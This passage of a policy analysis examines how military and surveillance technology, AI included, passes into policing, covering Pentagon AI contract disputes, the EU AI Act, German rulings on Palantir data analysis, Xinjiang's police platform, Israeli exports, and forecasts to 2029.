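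The ban on tracking people with purchased data is a real concession because it goes further than the law. But the word "intentionally" leaves room for an agency to sweep up Americans' data while looking for someone else, and outsiders would struggle to prove what the agency intended. OpenAI kept some practical control by running the models on its own cloud service and assigning staff with security clearances to the work. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater".

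Google reached an agreement in April, according to The Information, a technology news site. The contract reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose" and states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, which makes these limits closer to a statement of intent. More than 600 employees had urged the company not to sign, many fewer than in 2018.

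The terms OpenAI got are hard to reconcile with the claim that the Pentagon couldn't accept any limit on domestic surveillance. Officials may have found wording tied to existing law easier to accept than a company's own definition, or they may have objected mainly to a supplier that argued in public, as Lin concluded, or both.

### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military decisions, which he said belong to the president and the people who elected him. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the case more carefully. He argues that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that one supplying critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael's court declaration gives an example of uncertainty that no commander could plan an operation around. He said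 that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

Anthropic replied that it had never tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner" or objected to any particular operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role beyond its usage policy.

The Pentagon's argument is strongest for weapons and battle plans, where delay can get people killed and the chain of command is clear. It is weaker for surveillance at home, because voters can hold a president to account for watching them only if they know about it. Congress has also never voted on whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyze purchased data about Americans, so an "any lawful use" clause leaves the question to the department's own lawyers. If Congress had voted to allow it, a vendor's refusal would look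 much more like a private veto over an elected government. Even then, the government could avoid the veto by buying from someone else, without calling the vendor a security risk.

Anthropic is right that the law lags behind the technology. Courts have taken five to ten years to rule on each new surveillance method, and a language model can read in days what would take hundreds of analysts a year. That gap is a reason for Congress to act, but not necessarily a reason for companies to set the limits themselves. Companies' limits are also less stable than laws. Google deleted its limits, and Anthropic loosened all but two of its restrictions for the Pentagon.

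The two limits also rest on different reasons. Unreliability is a good objection to autonomous weapons, and engineers are well placed to raise it, but it should weaken as models improve. Better models make mass surveillance more dangerous, because the agency can find and profile more people accurately. A company that objected to surveillance only because its product made mistakes would eventually have no reason left to refuse. Anthropic has also said that it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that still applies when the models are accurate.

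The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but doesn't want people to depend on the company for protection from surveillance. In *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF argues that a few powerful people in closed-door negotiations should not decide how exposed everyone else is to surveillance, and that Congress has abdicated its responsibility. It adds that Anthropic and other companies might help with some surveillance under certain conditions.

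This is the most persuasive of the three positions because it explains what is wrong with the other two. The people whose data is at stake had no part in negotiating Anthropic's contract or OpenAI's and couldn't sue over a breach. The position's practical weakness is that Congress has passed none of the proposed limits, so for now the alternative to a contractual limit is often no specific limit.

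### When rivals accept

A company's refusal blocks a use only if the buyer has no other supplier. The Pentagon replaced Google on Maven, and it had lined up replacements for Claude. Court documents showed OpenAI and other rivals preparing to take over from Anthropic in parts of the federal government, according to TechSpot. Switching models takes the Pentagon money and time, since staff have to test the new model and rebuild the systems connected to the old one, but the delay is only months.

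The delay lasts longer when the refused product is much better than the alternatives. Even after the break, the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. By April, press reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. But having a better model gives a supplier less leverage over mass surveillance, because sorting through posts and location records doesn't need the best model. An agency could use an older one, or one that anyone can download and run.

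Refusal can also work indirectly, through publicity. Few people outside the industry had noticed "any lawful use" clauses before Anthropic rejected one. The reaction helped push OpenAI into stricter terms, and Senator Slotkin's bill came out of the same dispute. That publicity probably did more than withholding Claude did. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of sanctions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and groups representing other contractors said their members feared similar treatment. A smaller company facing that risk might well sign such a clause.

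None of these Pentagon contracts controls what a police department or ICE does with the same models. Those agencies buy separately, often through a company such as Palantir that can replace one language model with another. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which negotiates shared contracts for civilian agencies, proposed requiring AI suppliers to license their models for "any lawful Government purpose". Under that rule, a company that wanted to keep its model out of immigration raids might have to give up the shared contracts.

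## Do other countries keep military and police AI apart?

The European Union's AI Act separates military and police AI according to how a system is used, so the same product can be exempt on an army base and regulated in a police station.

### When a military system falls under the AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, exempts AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*). The exemption applies whether soldiers or a private contractor run the system.

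If an army lends a city's police its software for following people in drone video, even for a weekend, the AI Act's military exemption doesn't cover the police use. According to *Recital 24*, explanatory text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, even a temporary switch to law enforcement brings a system under the Act, and whoever makes the switch has to ensure that it complies. A company that sells one product to both armies and police has to comply from the start, though the army can still use its copy without following the rules. A recital isn't binding by itself, but judges use recitals to interpret the articles, and the word "exclusively" in the article supports the same reading.

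This directly addresses vendor reuse and military loans, which US law mostly does not regulate. The phrase "national security" is the weak point, because police also hunt terrorists and a government could claim that a police unit's tool serves national security and is therefore exempt. The Verfassungsblog article predicts legal uncertainty because national security is hard to distinguish from ordinary public security, which the Act does cover.

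### What police in the EU must do, and by when

Bans on some uses have applied since February 2025. Police may not use AI that relies solely on a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. Nobody may build a face database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the web, as Clearview AI did. Forecasts of where crime will happen, like PredPol's, aren't banned.

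The text published by the Council of the European Union bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law allowing these uses. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

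Most other police AI that assesses people counts as high-risk. Its makers must test it for accuracy, document how it works, keep logs and design it so that humans can oversee it. Police must assess its effect on people's rights before first using it. A maker can seek an exemption by arguing that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, much as Homeland Security did for ELITE, but not if the system profiles people. A map that ranks addresses by the chance of finding a particular person there would probably be hard to exempt.

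The EU also makes some allowances for police. They register high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, and in urgent cases they can start using a system before the usual checks are finished.

None of the high-risk rules apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but Parliament and the member states agreed in May to postpone them. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives the new date for law enforcement and border management as 2 December 2027. The postponement took effect on 27 July, days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply, so a police force that buys a tool soon may not have to follow the rules for several years.

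### The German ruling on police data analysis

Germany already has a constitutional test in force. Hesse was the first German state to buy Gotham, the Palantir platform developed partly with intelligence money, and its police call their version hessenDATA. Hesse passed a law permitting its use in 2018. Hamburg passed a nearly identical law the next year but hadn't yet used it when the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on both laws in February 2023.

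Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that analyzing stored data by machine interferes with the rights of everyone whose data is analyzed, according to the headnotes to *Automated data analysis* (2023). That includes witnesses and victims as well as suspects. The court reasoned that combining old records can produce new information about a person, sometimes close to a full profile, that no single record contained. American courts mostly ask whether police invaded the privacy of the person they were tracking, and they rarely ask this about records police already hold.

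The court didn't ban the method. It accepted that police face more data than they can search by hand and that software can find signs of serious crime that officers would miss. It then tied the conditions for using the software to how much the software may do:

- If a law lets police analyze almost any data by almost any method, they may do so only to protect especially weighty interests, such as life or liberty, and only when there is an identifiable danger. Roughly, there must be facts suggesting that a crime of a recognizable kind will happen within a foreseeable time.
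- If the law limits the data and methods enough to make the intrusion less severe, preventing crimes of considerable weight can justify the analysis, still with an identifiable danger.
- If the software can reveal no more than officers could realistically have found by slower work, police may need only to respect the purposes for which they collected the data.

Hesse and Hamburg had both allowed the use of nearly unlimited data and methods, including self-learning systems, without requiring an identifiable danger. Their governments argued that the software couldn't do everything the laws allowed. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), this didn't matter because judges must assess what a law permits, even if the technology arrives later. This approach suits AI much better than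 waiting to see what each new version does.

The court struck down Hamburg's law immediately but let Hesse's continue until the end of September 2023 under temporary conditions. Police had to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and have reason to expect similar crimes that would endanger life or the state. They also had to explain each use in writing and leave out data from wiretaps, undercover officers and similar sources.

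### What the states did next

Hesse rewrote its law in July 2023. The new law adds a category of use that requires an identifiable danger, lists the kinds of police data that can be used, and bars data from bugged homes and from remote searches of computers. It also requires officers to give reasons for their searches, which the system logs. The law leaves much of the detail to administrative rules that the police authorities can write without the state parliament.

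Six people, including activists and football fans who had often come into contact with the police, challenged the new law in June 2024. Their lawyer, Tobias Singelnstein of Frankfurt's Goethe University, argues in the complaint (Singelnstein (2024), in *Verfassungsbeschwerde*) that the law still sets no real limit on data or methods. He also explains that people seldom learn they are under secret surveillance, so to bring such a case they need only show some likelihood of being affected. American challengers must meet a much higher standard.

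In December 2024, with that case pending, Hesse lifted restrictions on using AI in the system. In *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, a statement to the court from a German hackers' association that opposes the law, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) object that the law now allows almost any technical design. They cite reporting by German public broadcasters that police use hessenDATA about 15,000 times a year, or some 60 times every working day. That is hard to reconcile with a tool for exceptional dangers, although some of those uses may be repeated searches in the same case. According to the same reporting, Hesse responded to the ruling mainly by hiding some results from the system's 2,000 users, while the system continued to process the underlying data.

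The statement also shows some limits of outside checks. Bavaria paid €430,000 for the Fraunhofer research institute to examine its Palantir software in 2023, but the examiners couldn't estimate how often it produced false hits, and Palantir has updated the software since.

Hesse's Green party challenged the amended law in the state's constitutional court in *Normenkontrollantrag* (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen im Hessischen Landtag, 2025). The party was in the governing coalition when Hesse bought the software and is now in opposition. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, challenges Bavaria's law in *Verfassungsbeschwerde Art. 61a BayPAG* (2025).

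The ruling also encouraged other governments to legislate. Bäuerle's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026) describes a wave of new federal and state laws since 2023 that authorize this kind of analysis. He counts nearly three dozen earlier cases on security agencies' data powers in which the court likewise asked lawmakers to fix the law instead of forbidding the method. Each time, lawmakers learn roughly how far they can go. Singelnstein's complaint quotes Bäuerle calling Hesse's rewrite a wordy sham restriction.

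One defense of the wave of laws is that a parliament that has to write down which data police may search, and when, has at least debated the matter. New Orleans's council didn't even know that its police were using Palantir. But the pressure is clearly toward more powers. In September 2026 both chambers of the federal parliament approved a new law for the federal police, after a vote in July had gone wrong (Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026)). The bill the lower house voted on in July included live facial recognition, according to taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026). The AI Act requires a national law of this sort before police can use the exceptions to its ban.

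The two sets of rules increasingly overlap. Pfeffer (2026) concludes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools will usually count as high-risk AI under the Act, so hessenDATA may have to satisfy both sets of rules from December 2027.

### Palantir's German customers

Four German states have Palantir contracts: Hesse, Bavaria, North Rhine-Westphalia and Baden-Württemberg. In November 2026 North Rhine-Westphalia announced that when its contract ends in October 2027, it would replace Palantir with Lens, a product of the Munich company Celonis, which won a Europe-wide competition. *One of four German states ends Palantir contract* (Monroy, 2026) puts the cost of the state's Palantir contract at €39 million over its full term, and the state's interior ministry expects to pay less for Lens.

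The police there aren't giving up the technology. Herbert Reul, the interior minister, said he had always made clear that he wouldn't take it away from investigators. Tom Jennissen of the civil rights group Digital Society told a reporter that the core problem was automated data processing, and that changing companies wouldn't necessarily improve it. He is right about privacy, but changing companies does address a separate concern, that US intelligence agencies could compel Palantir to reveal what its German customers do.

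Bavaria is keeping Palantir's software for now. Its contract ends in April 2027, with the option of up to four one-year extensions. The state's interior ministry said in September that one extension seemed necessary until a German or European product was ready. In November, the ministry told reporters that police couldn't do without the software in the meantime, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. Baden-Württemberg has a €25 million contract until 2030 and expects its system to be running by the end of 2026, but is already looking for an alternative, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Warum Baden-Württemberg zunächst weiter an Palantir festhält*.

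### Switzerland's decision not to buy

According to Monroy, Switzerland doesn't use Palantir, and its military decided against it. The Swiss magazine Republik reported in December 2025 that the company had courted federal agencies for years without success, and that an internal army assessment had raised concerns about US authorities getting access to Swiss data. Palantir disputes parts of this account and went to court to demand a right of reply.

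As far as is publicly known, the army's reasons concerned secrecy and dependence on a foreign supplier. No court or parliament decided that police shouldn't have such a tool, so the agencies could change their minds or buy something similar elsewhere. ChapsVision, the French company replacing Palantir at France's domestic intelligence service, says it is talking to governments including Switzerland's.

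### The police platform in Xinjiang

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform for the police in Xinjiang, a region of western China where most people belong to Muslim minorities such as the Uyghurs. CETC is a state-owned company that also makes radars and command systems for the Chinese armed forces.

Most of what outsiders know about how officers use the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The group obtained the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform. It then worked with Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the app and reconstruct the screens an officer would see.

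The app collects personal details such as blood type, height and car color, lets officials report anything they find suspicious, and sends them to investigate people the platform has flagged. The platform might flag someone for using a phone registered to another person, or for leaving their home district without permission. If a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, an official visits, asks why and picks an answer from a menu, such as new appliances or building work. The app singles out 36 types of people, including those who avoid their neighbors or stop using a smartphone, and treats 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many VPNs. Supervisors can also use it to check whether officials complete their tasks.

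Leaked Chinese documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to detention camps, which the government calls education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

The design arguably follows military command systems. "Integrated joint operations" is a term from Chinese military doctrine for services that fight together using shared information. The platform also works somewhat like a command system. Cameras, checkpoints and officials send data to the center, which picks out targets and sends orders to people on the ground, who report back.

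Human Rights Watch's findings suggest that the resemblance is more in organization than in technology. The rules it could identify were simple, such as "if the driver isn't the registered owner, investigate". Its researchers could examine only the app, so the central system may do more, but nobody has shown that it contains code written for the armed forces. The harm came from an enormous amount of data, very broad grounds for suspicion and officials with the power to detain anyone on the list, and it didn't depend on sophisticated AI.

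Human Rights Watch also concluded that many, perhaps all, of these practices appeared to break Chinese law. China therefore had written rules, but no independent court could apply them to the platform.

### Israeli exports

Critics often describe the occupied Palestinian territories as a place where Israeli companies test surveillance tools before selling them abroad. The journalist Antony Loewenstein makes this case in *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023). Proving it for a particular tool requires evidence that Israeli forces used the tool on Palestinians before a foreign police or border agency bought it. Such evidence is public for few tools.

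The best evidence of a transfer is in border surveillance. The defense company Elbit supplied detection equipment for the barrier Israel began building in the West Bank in 2002. In 2014, US Customs and Border Protection gave Elbit's American subsidiary a $145 million contract for surveillance towers in Arizona. The customer, purpose and dates are consistent with a transfer, but the towers may not have been the same equipment Elbit supplied for the barrier.

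Facial recognition is a less clear case. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Israeli military intelligence was using software from the Israeli company Corsight in Gaza, and that it had wrongly identified some people as wanted. Essex Police, in England, began regularly using Corsight's software in street cameras the same year. The two uses came so close together that the software's use in Gaza can't have shaped it much before Essex chose it.

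The known dates for Pegasus, phone-hacking spyware from the Israeli company NSO, don't support the idea that it was tested on Palestinians and then exported. Mexico was a customer by 2011. In 2021, researchers found Pegasus on the phones of six Palestinian rights activists, and the earliest of those infections dated from 2020. Israeli forces may have used it on Palestinians much earlier without anyone finding out.

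Other claims lack evidence at one step or another. Amnesty International documented in 2023 that a system called Red Wolf scans Palestinians' faces at checkpoints in Hebron, but no foreign sale of it appears to be public. AnyVision, an Israeli face-matching company, supplied checkpoints between the West Bank and Israel. NBC News reported in 2019 that its technology was also used for secret surveillance deeper inside the West Bank, and Microsoft, then an investor, hired lawyers to investigate. They confirmed the technology's use at the checkpoints and found no evidence that AnyVision ran a mass surveillance program in the West Bank, but Microsoft still sold its stake.

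A company's own boast that a product is battle-tested doesn't fill any of these gaps.

Israeli companies need a license from the Defense Ministry to export military and surveillance technology. After the United States blacklisted NSO in November 2021, the ministry reportedly cut the list of countries that could buy cyber tools from 102 to 37. But it bases licensing decisions on Israel's security and foreign relations, and the buyer's country decides whether its police need a warrant to use the technology.

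### Which tests come before police use?

| Place | Legal test before police use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Safety and rights checks for high-risk systems, including former military ones | Bans in force; high-risk rules from December 2027 |
| Germany | A specific law, with stricter conditions the more the software may do | In force; several challenges pending |
| Switzerland | None behind the refusals to buy Palantir | Agencies could still buy |
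| Xinjiang | None that an independent court enforces | Platform built and used without one |
| Israeli exports | An export license, based on the seller's interests | Warrants depend on the buyer's country |

Germany's test is the only one in the table shown to have stopped a police power before police used it. Hamburg's police never ran a search under the law the court struck down, because people could challenge the law itself without first finding out that they had been searched. Hesse's police were already using Palantir when their case reached the court. The judges let them continue for seven months under a list of conditions, and they still have the software.

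## What does the record predict for targeting and surveillance AI?

Few controls have permanently taken a military technology away from police. More often, they have changed who supplies it or who must approve it.

| Control | Case | What it stopped | Timing | Did it last? | Did the capability return another way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential order | Obama (2015) and Biden (2022) limits on surplus | Bayonets, tracked vehicles, silencers | 25 years or more after transfers began | No, each lasted under three years | Police could buy similar items throughout |
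| Statute | Congress ends Total Information Awareness (2003) | A Pentagon office and its budget | Before the system was ready | Yes | Yes, parts moved to the NSA |
| Statute | Bans on armed police drones (eight states by the end of 2017) | Armed drones | Before first use | Apparently | No known case |
| Court ruling | *Kyllo* (2001) | Thermal scans of homes without a warrant | 9 years after first known use | Yes | Partly, marshals used radar in 2013 |
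| Court ruling | *Carpenter* (2018) | Getting phone companies' location records without a warrant | 7 years after | Yes | Yes, agencies buy location data |
| Court ruling | Baltimore's planes (2021) | Filming a whole city | 5 years after | Yes | Not by plane |
| Court ruling | Hamburg's police law (2023) | Data analysis with almost no limits | Before first use | Yes | Partly, other German states passed new laws |
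| Local vote | Oakland's Domain Awareness Center (2014) | The part beyond the port | Before first use | Yes | Partly, the city pays for Flock cameras |
| Local vote | New Orleans (2020) | Police facial recognition | After first use, start date unclear | No, partly lifted in 2022 | Yes, through a private camera network |
| Local vote | San Francisco (2022) | Robots that kill | Before first use | So far | No |
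| Agency AI rule | White House memo, applied to ELITE (2025) | Nothing | Two months before ELITE started | Still in force | ELITE never stopped |
| Company refusal | Google leaves Project Maven (2018) | One supplier | About a year after Maven began | No, Google dropped its pledges in 2025 | Yes, Palantir took over |
| Company refusal | Axon keeps face matching off its body cameras (2019) | The main supplier | Before first use | Six years | Axon began a trial in Canada |
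| Company refusal | Anthropic's two limits (2026) | One supplier | About two years after agencies adopted Claude | Anthropic still refuses | Yes, rivals accepted broader terms |

### Which conditions seem to matter

In these cases, the timing of a control predicts whether it worked better than its type does. When police or soldiers already had a tool, they nearly always kept it, got it back or found something similar. Baltimore's planes are the main exception, and the city had stopped flying them before the court ruled. Controls that came before first use did better, although the end of Total Information Awareness and the White House memo show that they can fail too. Part of this difference may only reflect that police give up a tool more easily if they have never had it.

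Five other conditions seem to help, and one is that people can see the technology. San Francisco's robots caused a national argument within a week, while parts of Total Information Awareness moved to the NSA under code names. But visibility isn't enough, since police kept their mine-resistant trucks even though everybody could see them.

It also helps if a known owner can take the tool back. The Pentagon could recall bayonets because it still owned them. A company can likewise switch off software that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a dataset that a broker has sold.

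Disclosing a purchase in advance gives opponents time to contest it. Maine requires a local vote before police can get a drone, and in November 2025 the Portland council rejected a $45,000 police drone 4–3, so the police had to go back to the council in March 2026, according to DroneXL's *Portland, Maine City Council Votes Again on Police Drone* (2026). In Syracuse, New York, the council bought $250,000 of drone hardware in 2024 but delayed approving the software four times in 2025, so the equipment sat unused, DroneXL (2025) reported. A vote to approve a tool does much less to control how it is used afterward. San Francisco's police flew drones about 350 times in 2024 and more than 3,500 times in the first five months of 2026, according to Lipton and Hussain (2026) in *La EFF a la Policía de San Francisco*, the Spanish version of an EFF post. They argue that the growth outpaced the department's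 written policy.

Someone also has to be able to sue, as Baltimore's activists could because the planes filmed almost everyone. Plaintiffs can still find it hard to get evidence. Law360's *Fed. Gov't Held In Contempt By Judge Over ICE Phone Data* reports that a California judge fined the government $500 a day for not letting experts copy the phones agents had used during immigration operations.

Finally, a rule should outlast the administration that wrote it. The two presidential orders didn't, but the statutes and rulings mostly have. But a statute can last because it requires little. Ohio's 2026 drone law requires a warrant only where police would have needed one to search in person, and it has several exceptions, according to Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026).

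### Reasons to distrust the pattern

Fourteen cases are too few to test six conditions, and anyone who knows the outcomes can find conditions that fit them. Some cases also overlap. For example, Maven and the Anthropic dispute both involve the Pentagon replacing one supplier.

The known cases aren't a random sample either. The public learned about ICE's face-scanning app from leaked emails. It learned more about the version for local police from a file on ICE's website called "developerPrivacyPolicy.pdf", as Biometric Update reports. Tools that never leaked are missing from the table, which probably makes the controls look better than they are. But the table also leaves out requests that the military quietly refused and proposals that police never made, and nobody knows whether these outnumber the missing tools.

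Forecasts are a fairer test because nobody can adjust them later. The forecasts below run to the end of 2029, almost a year into the next presidency, and their percentages are rough judgments.

### Software that ranks people for arrest

ELITE, the map that ICE officers use to choose where to make arrests, meets almost none of the conditions. Residents can't see it, no council voted on it, and Homeland Security decided that the strict AI rules don't apply to it. The woman arrested in Woodburn, Oregon, could sue, but the judge's order limits arrests without restricting use of the map.

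There is about an 85 percent chance that ICE will still be using ELITE or a successor at the end of 2029 and that no court or statute will have barred the agency from choosing targets with it. ICE has kept Palantir's case database under three presidents from both parties. The database's records also have more and more uses, and each new use gives another office a reason to keep the system. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes Maine court records showing how ICE's data on a person can reach the officers who screen travelers at the border.

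The best argument against this forecast is that Los Angeles police gave up LASER, which ranked people by points, after an audit found that they couldn't show it worked. Lawsuits could also end ELITE by forcing ICE to reveal how often its addresses are wrong, and a president with different immigration priorities would have little reason to defend it. But LASER ended because the police had to answer to a city inspector general. Hubbard, of the American Immigration Council, writes in *Mission Creep* (2026) that the government has sidelined or shut down Homeland Security's internal watchdogs.

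The forecast fails if a court or Congress limits the map itself, or if ICE drops ELITE without replacing it.

### Facial recognition on officers' phones

ICE officers can point a phone at someone's face and look for a name using an app called Mobile Fortify. The app uses the system that photographs travelers as they enter or leave the country, according to 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. It is therefore a border tool now used inland, although American soldiers in Iraq did much the same with other devices. The app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and officers have used it on protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). People can't opt out, and ICE keeps the data for 15 years even if the person is a US citizen,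 EPIC (2025) reports.

Local police now have a version of ICE's facial recognition app too. About 1,300 agencies take part in a program that lets their officers make immigration arrests for ICE during ordinary police work, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). Their app compares a face with more than 250 million records, 404 Media reports. It then displays either an instruction not to detain the person under ICE's authority or a code for getting more information from ICE. Neither result includes the likelihood that the match is correct.

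Even a low error rate would affect many people. If each of the 1,300 agencies scanned ten people a day who shouldn't match any record, and the app wrongly matched one in a thousand, there would be 13 wrong matches a day, or about 4,700 a year. The real error rate in street use is not public. In Woodburn, the app returned two different people from two scans of the same woman.

The agency AI rule has done little here. Homeland Security classified Mobile Fortify, but not ELITE, as high-impact. But Wired reported in early 2026 that ICE was using Mobile Fortify before finishing the required impact assessment. Senator Ed Markey proposed a ban in February, a month after Representative Thompson's narrower bill, and Congress has passed neither.

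Federal officers will probably still be scanning faces on the street without a warrant at the end of 2029 (about a 75 percent chance). Local police use will vary more, because states can forbid their officers to work for ICE, and several do.

There is a good case that the courts will act sooner. Someone who has a phone pointed at them knows a search may be happening, unlike people on ELITE's map, and a citizen detained after a wrong match would make a sympathetic plaintiff. A judge could also extend *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, since a scan identifies a stranger in a crowd and links them to a government file. But both rulings concerned records of where people had been over time, and courts have usually let police look at a face in public. The forecast would be wrong if the Supreme Court or several appeals courts required suspicion or a warrant for a scan, or if Congress banned scanning.

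### Language models reading purchased data

This technology meets none of the five conditions. The public can't see it, the broker can sell the same file again, and no elected body votes on the purchase. The people in the file don't know about it, so they can't show a court that it harmed them. The main specific limits are the Pentagon's own manual and the surveillance terms in OpenAI's contract, and officials can change the manual or renegotiate the contract terms without a public vote.

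Parts of such a system are already in use. Hubbard describes ICE tools in Minnesota that monitor social media and let agents track large groups. Companies market these tools for use at protests. Adding a language model to read the posts would be cheap.

Congress will probably not require a warrant for purchased data by the end of 2029 (about 75 percent). If a federal agency uses language models to profile Americans from such data, the public will most likely learn of it from a leak, a lawsuit or an inspector general.

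The argument against the first part of this forecast is fairly strong. The House passed a warrant requirement in 2024, Montana has one for its own agencies, and six justices held in *Chatrie* that people keep some privacy in location data that a company holds. A court could decide that the government can't buy data it would need a warrant to demand, but someone has to be in a position to bring that case.

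The first part of the prediction would be wrong if Congress passed a warrant law, and the second if an agency announced such a program before anyone exposed it. A lack of news about such programs would not show whether agencies had held back or kept the work secret. Only auditors with access to the agencies' systems could tell.

### Armed and self-guiding police drones and robots

In July 2016, a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers and then held off the police for hours. The police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and set off the charge. It was the first time US police had killed a suspect with a robot, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022). The Policing Project says US police have not done so since.

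The Dallas robot was ordinary bomb-squad equipment, of a kind the Pentagon also lends police as surplus. A ban on buying armed robots wouldn't have prevented the killing, but a rule on how police may use robots would have. San Francisco's board adopted such a rule in 2022, when it unanimously withdrew its approval of deadly force by robot.

State laws mostly regulate drones. Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin had barred police from arming them by 2017, and Florida joined them later that year, according to *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law*, a 2023 Verge article. Oregon also bars police from accepting armed drones as military surplus. North Dakota legalized some armed police drones by accident. In 2015 Rick Becker, a Republican state representative, proposed banning all weapons on police drones, but the final law banned only lethal ones. This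 left weapons such as tear gas, rubber bullets and Tasers legal, according to WRVO's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015). When Becker tried again in 2019, the state's association of counties objected that such weapons keep citizens and officers safe, according to minutes published by the North Dakota Legislature. Laws on unmanned aircraft also don't normally cover wheeled robots like the one in Dallas.

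Police can seriously argue for keeping the option of armed robots, since a robot can take a risk that an officer would otherwise meet with a gun. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have banned armed robots with no exception for police. He wrote that police sometimes use remote-controlled robots to "deploy less-lethal force to drive these suspects into the open", according to DroneXL (2024). In June 2026, sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County disarmed a suspect with a magnet hanging from a drone (*California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff*, 2026).

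Opponents worry that police would use armed robots too often. The American Civil Liberties Union argues that robots make it too easy to use force from a distance. The Policing Project adds that people on a screen may seem less human to an officer, that weapons can misfire and that hackers could take over the machine. It recommends a moratorium on robots' use of both lethal and less-lethal force while a task force studies the question. That seems reasonable, since nobody has good data on how armed robots change police behavior, though officers confronting a barricaded gunman would face more danger without them.

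Informal barriers to arming police drones weakened in 2026. Skydio, the main supplier of police drones, had long promised publicly not to put weapons on its aircraft. In a June podcast interview, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said that weaponization was "not our place to decide", according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026). He was asked about the military, but EFF points out that company policies currently do more than laws to determine whether police can arm drones.

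Florida is also paying more than $1.1 million over two years for drones inside schools. Campus Guardian Angel, a company in Austin, Texas, has installed about 40 at Deltona High School near Orlando. If an alarm goes off, pilots in Austin fly the drones at the attacker, using sirens, flashing lights and, if needed, pepper spray. In WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*, the founder says he got the idea from "how successful these little drones were against people with guns in Ukraine". That origin fits the boomerang thesis better than most police drones do. EFF objects that the public demonstrations use mannequins that don't move, and that a gunman shooting at a drone could hit people fleeing behind it. Four years earlier, most of Axon's ethics board resigned over a similar plan by the company.

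Drones can already fly themselves to an emergency call, but no US police department is known to let software decide whether to use force. The Florida drones have human pilots.

Armed drones and robots meet more of the conditions than the other three technologies. People can see them, several states banned them before police had any, and most proposals become public before a purchase. Lethal drones and robots will probably not be regular equipment in any US police department at the end of 2029 (about 90 percent). Police are more likely to adopt less-lethal versions, because many places have no law against them, as Guariglia (2026) warned on November 30 in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*. At least one department will probably have a regular program of drones that carry pepper spray or something similar, not counting programs in schools (about 60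 percent).

An emergency could prove the first of these forecasts wrong. Dallas police improvised a killing by robot in a few hours, and one such killing in about ten years suggests roughly a one-in-four chance of another by the end of 2029. Another would not refute a forecast about regular equipment, but a successful rescue might persuade a legislature to allow more, as might an attack on a crowd by a non-police armed drone. The less-lethal forecast faces the opposite objection, because public anger stopped both Axon and San Francisco within days.

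The first forecast would be wrong if a police department adopted lethal drones or robots as standard equipment. The second would be wrong if no police department had a regular program for less-lethal drones by the end of 2029.
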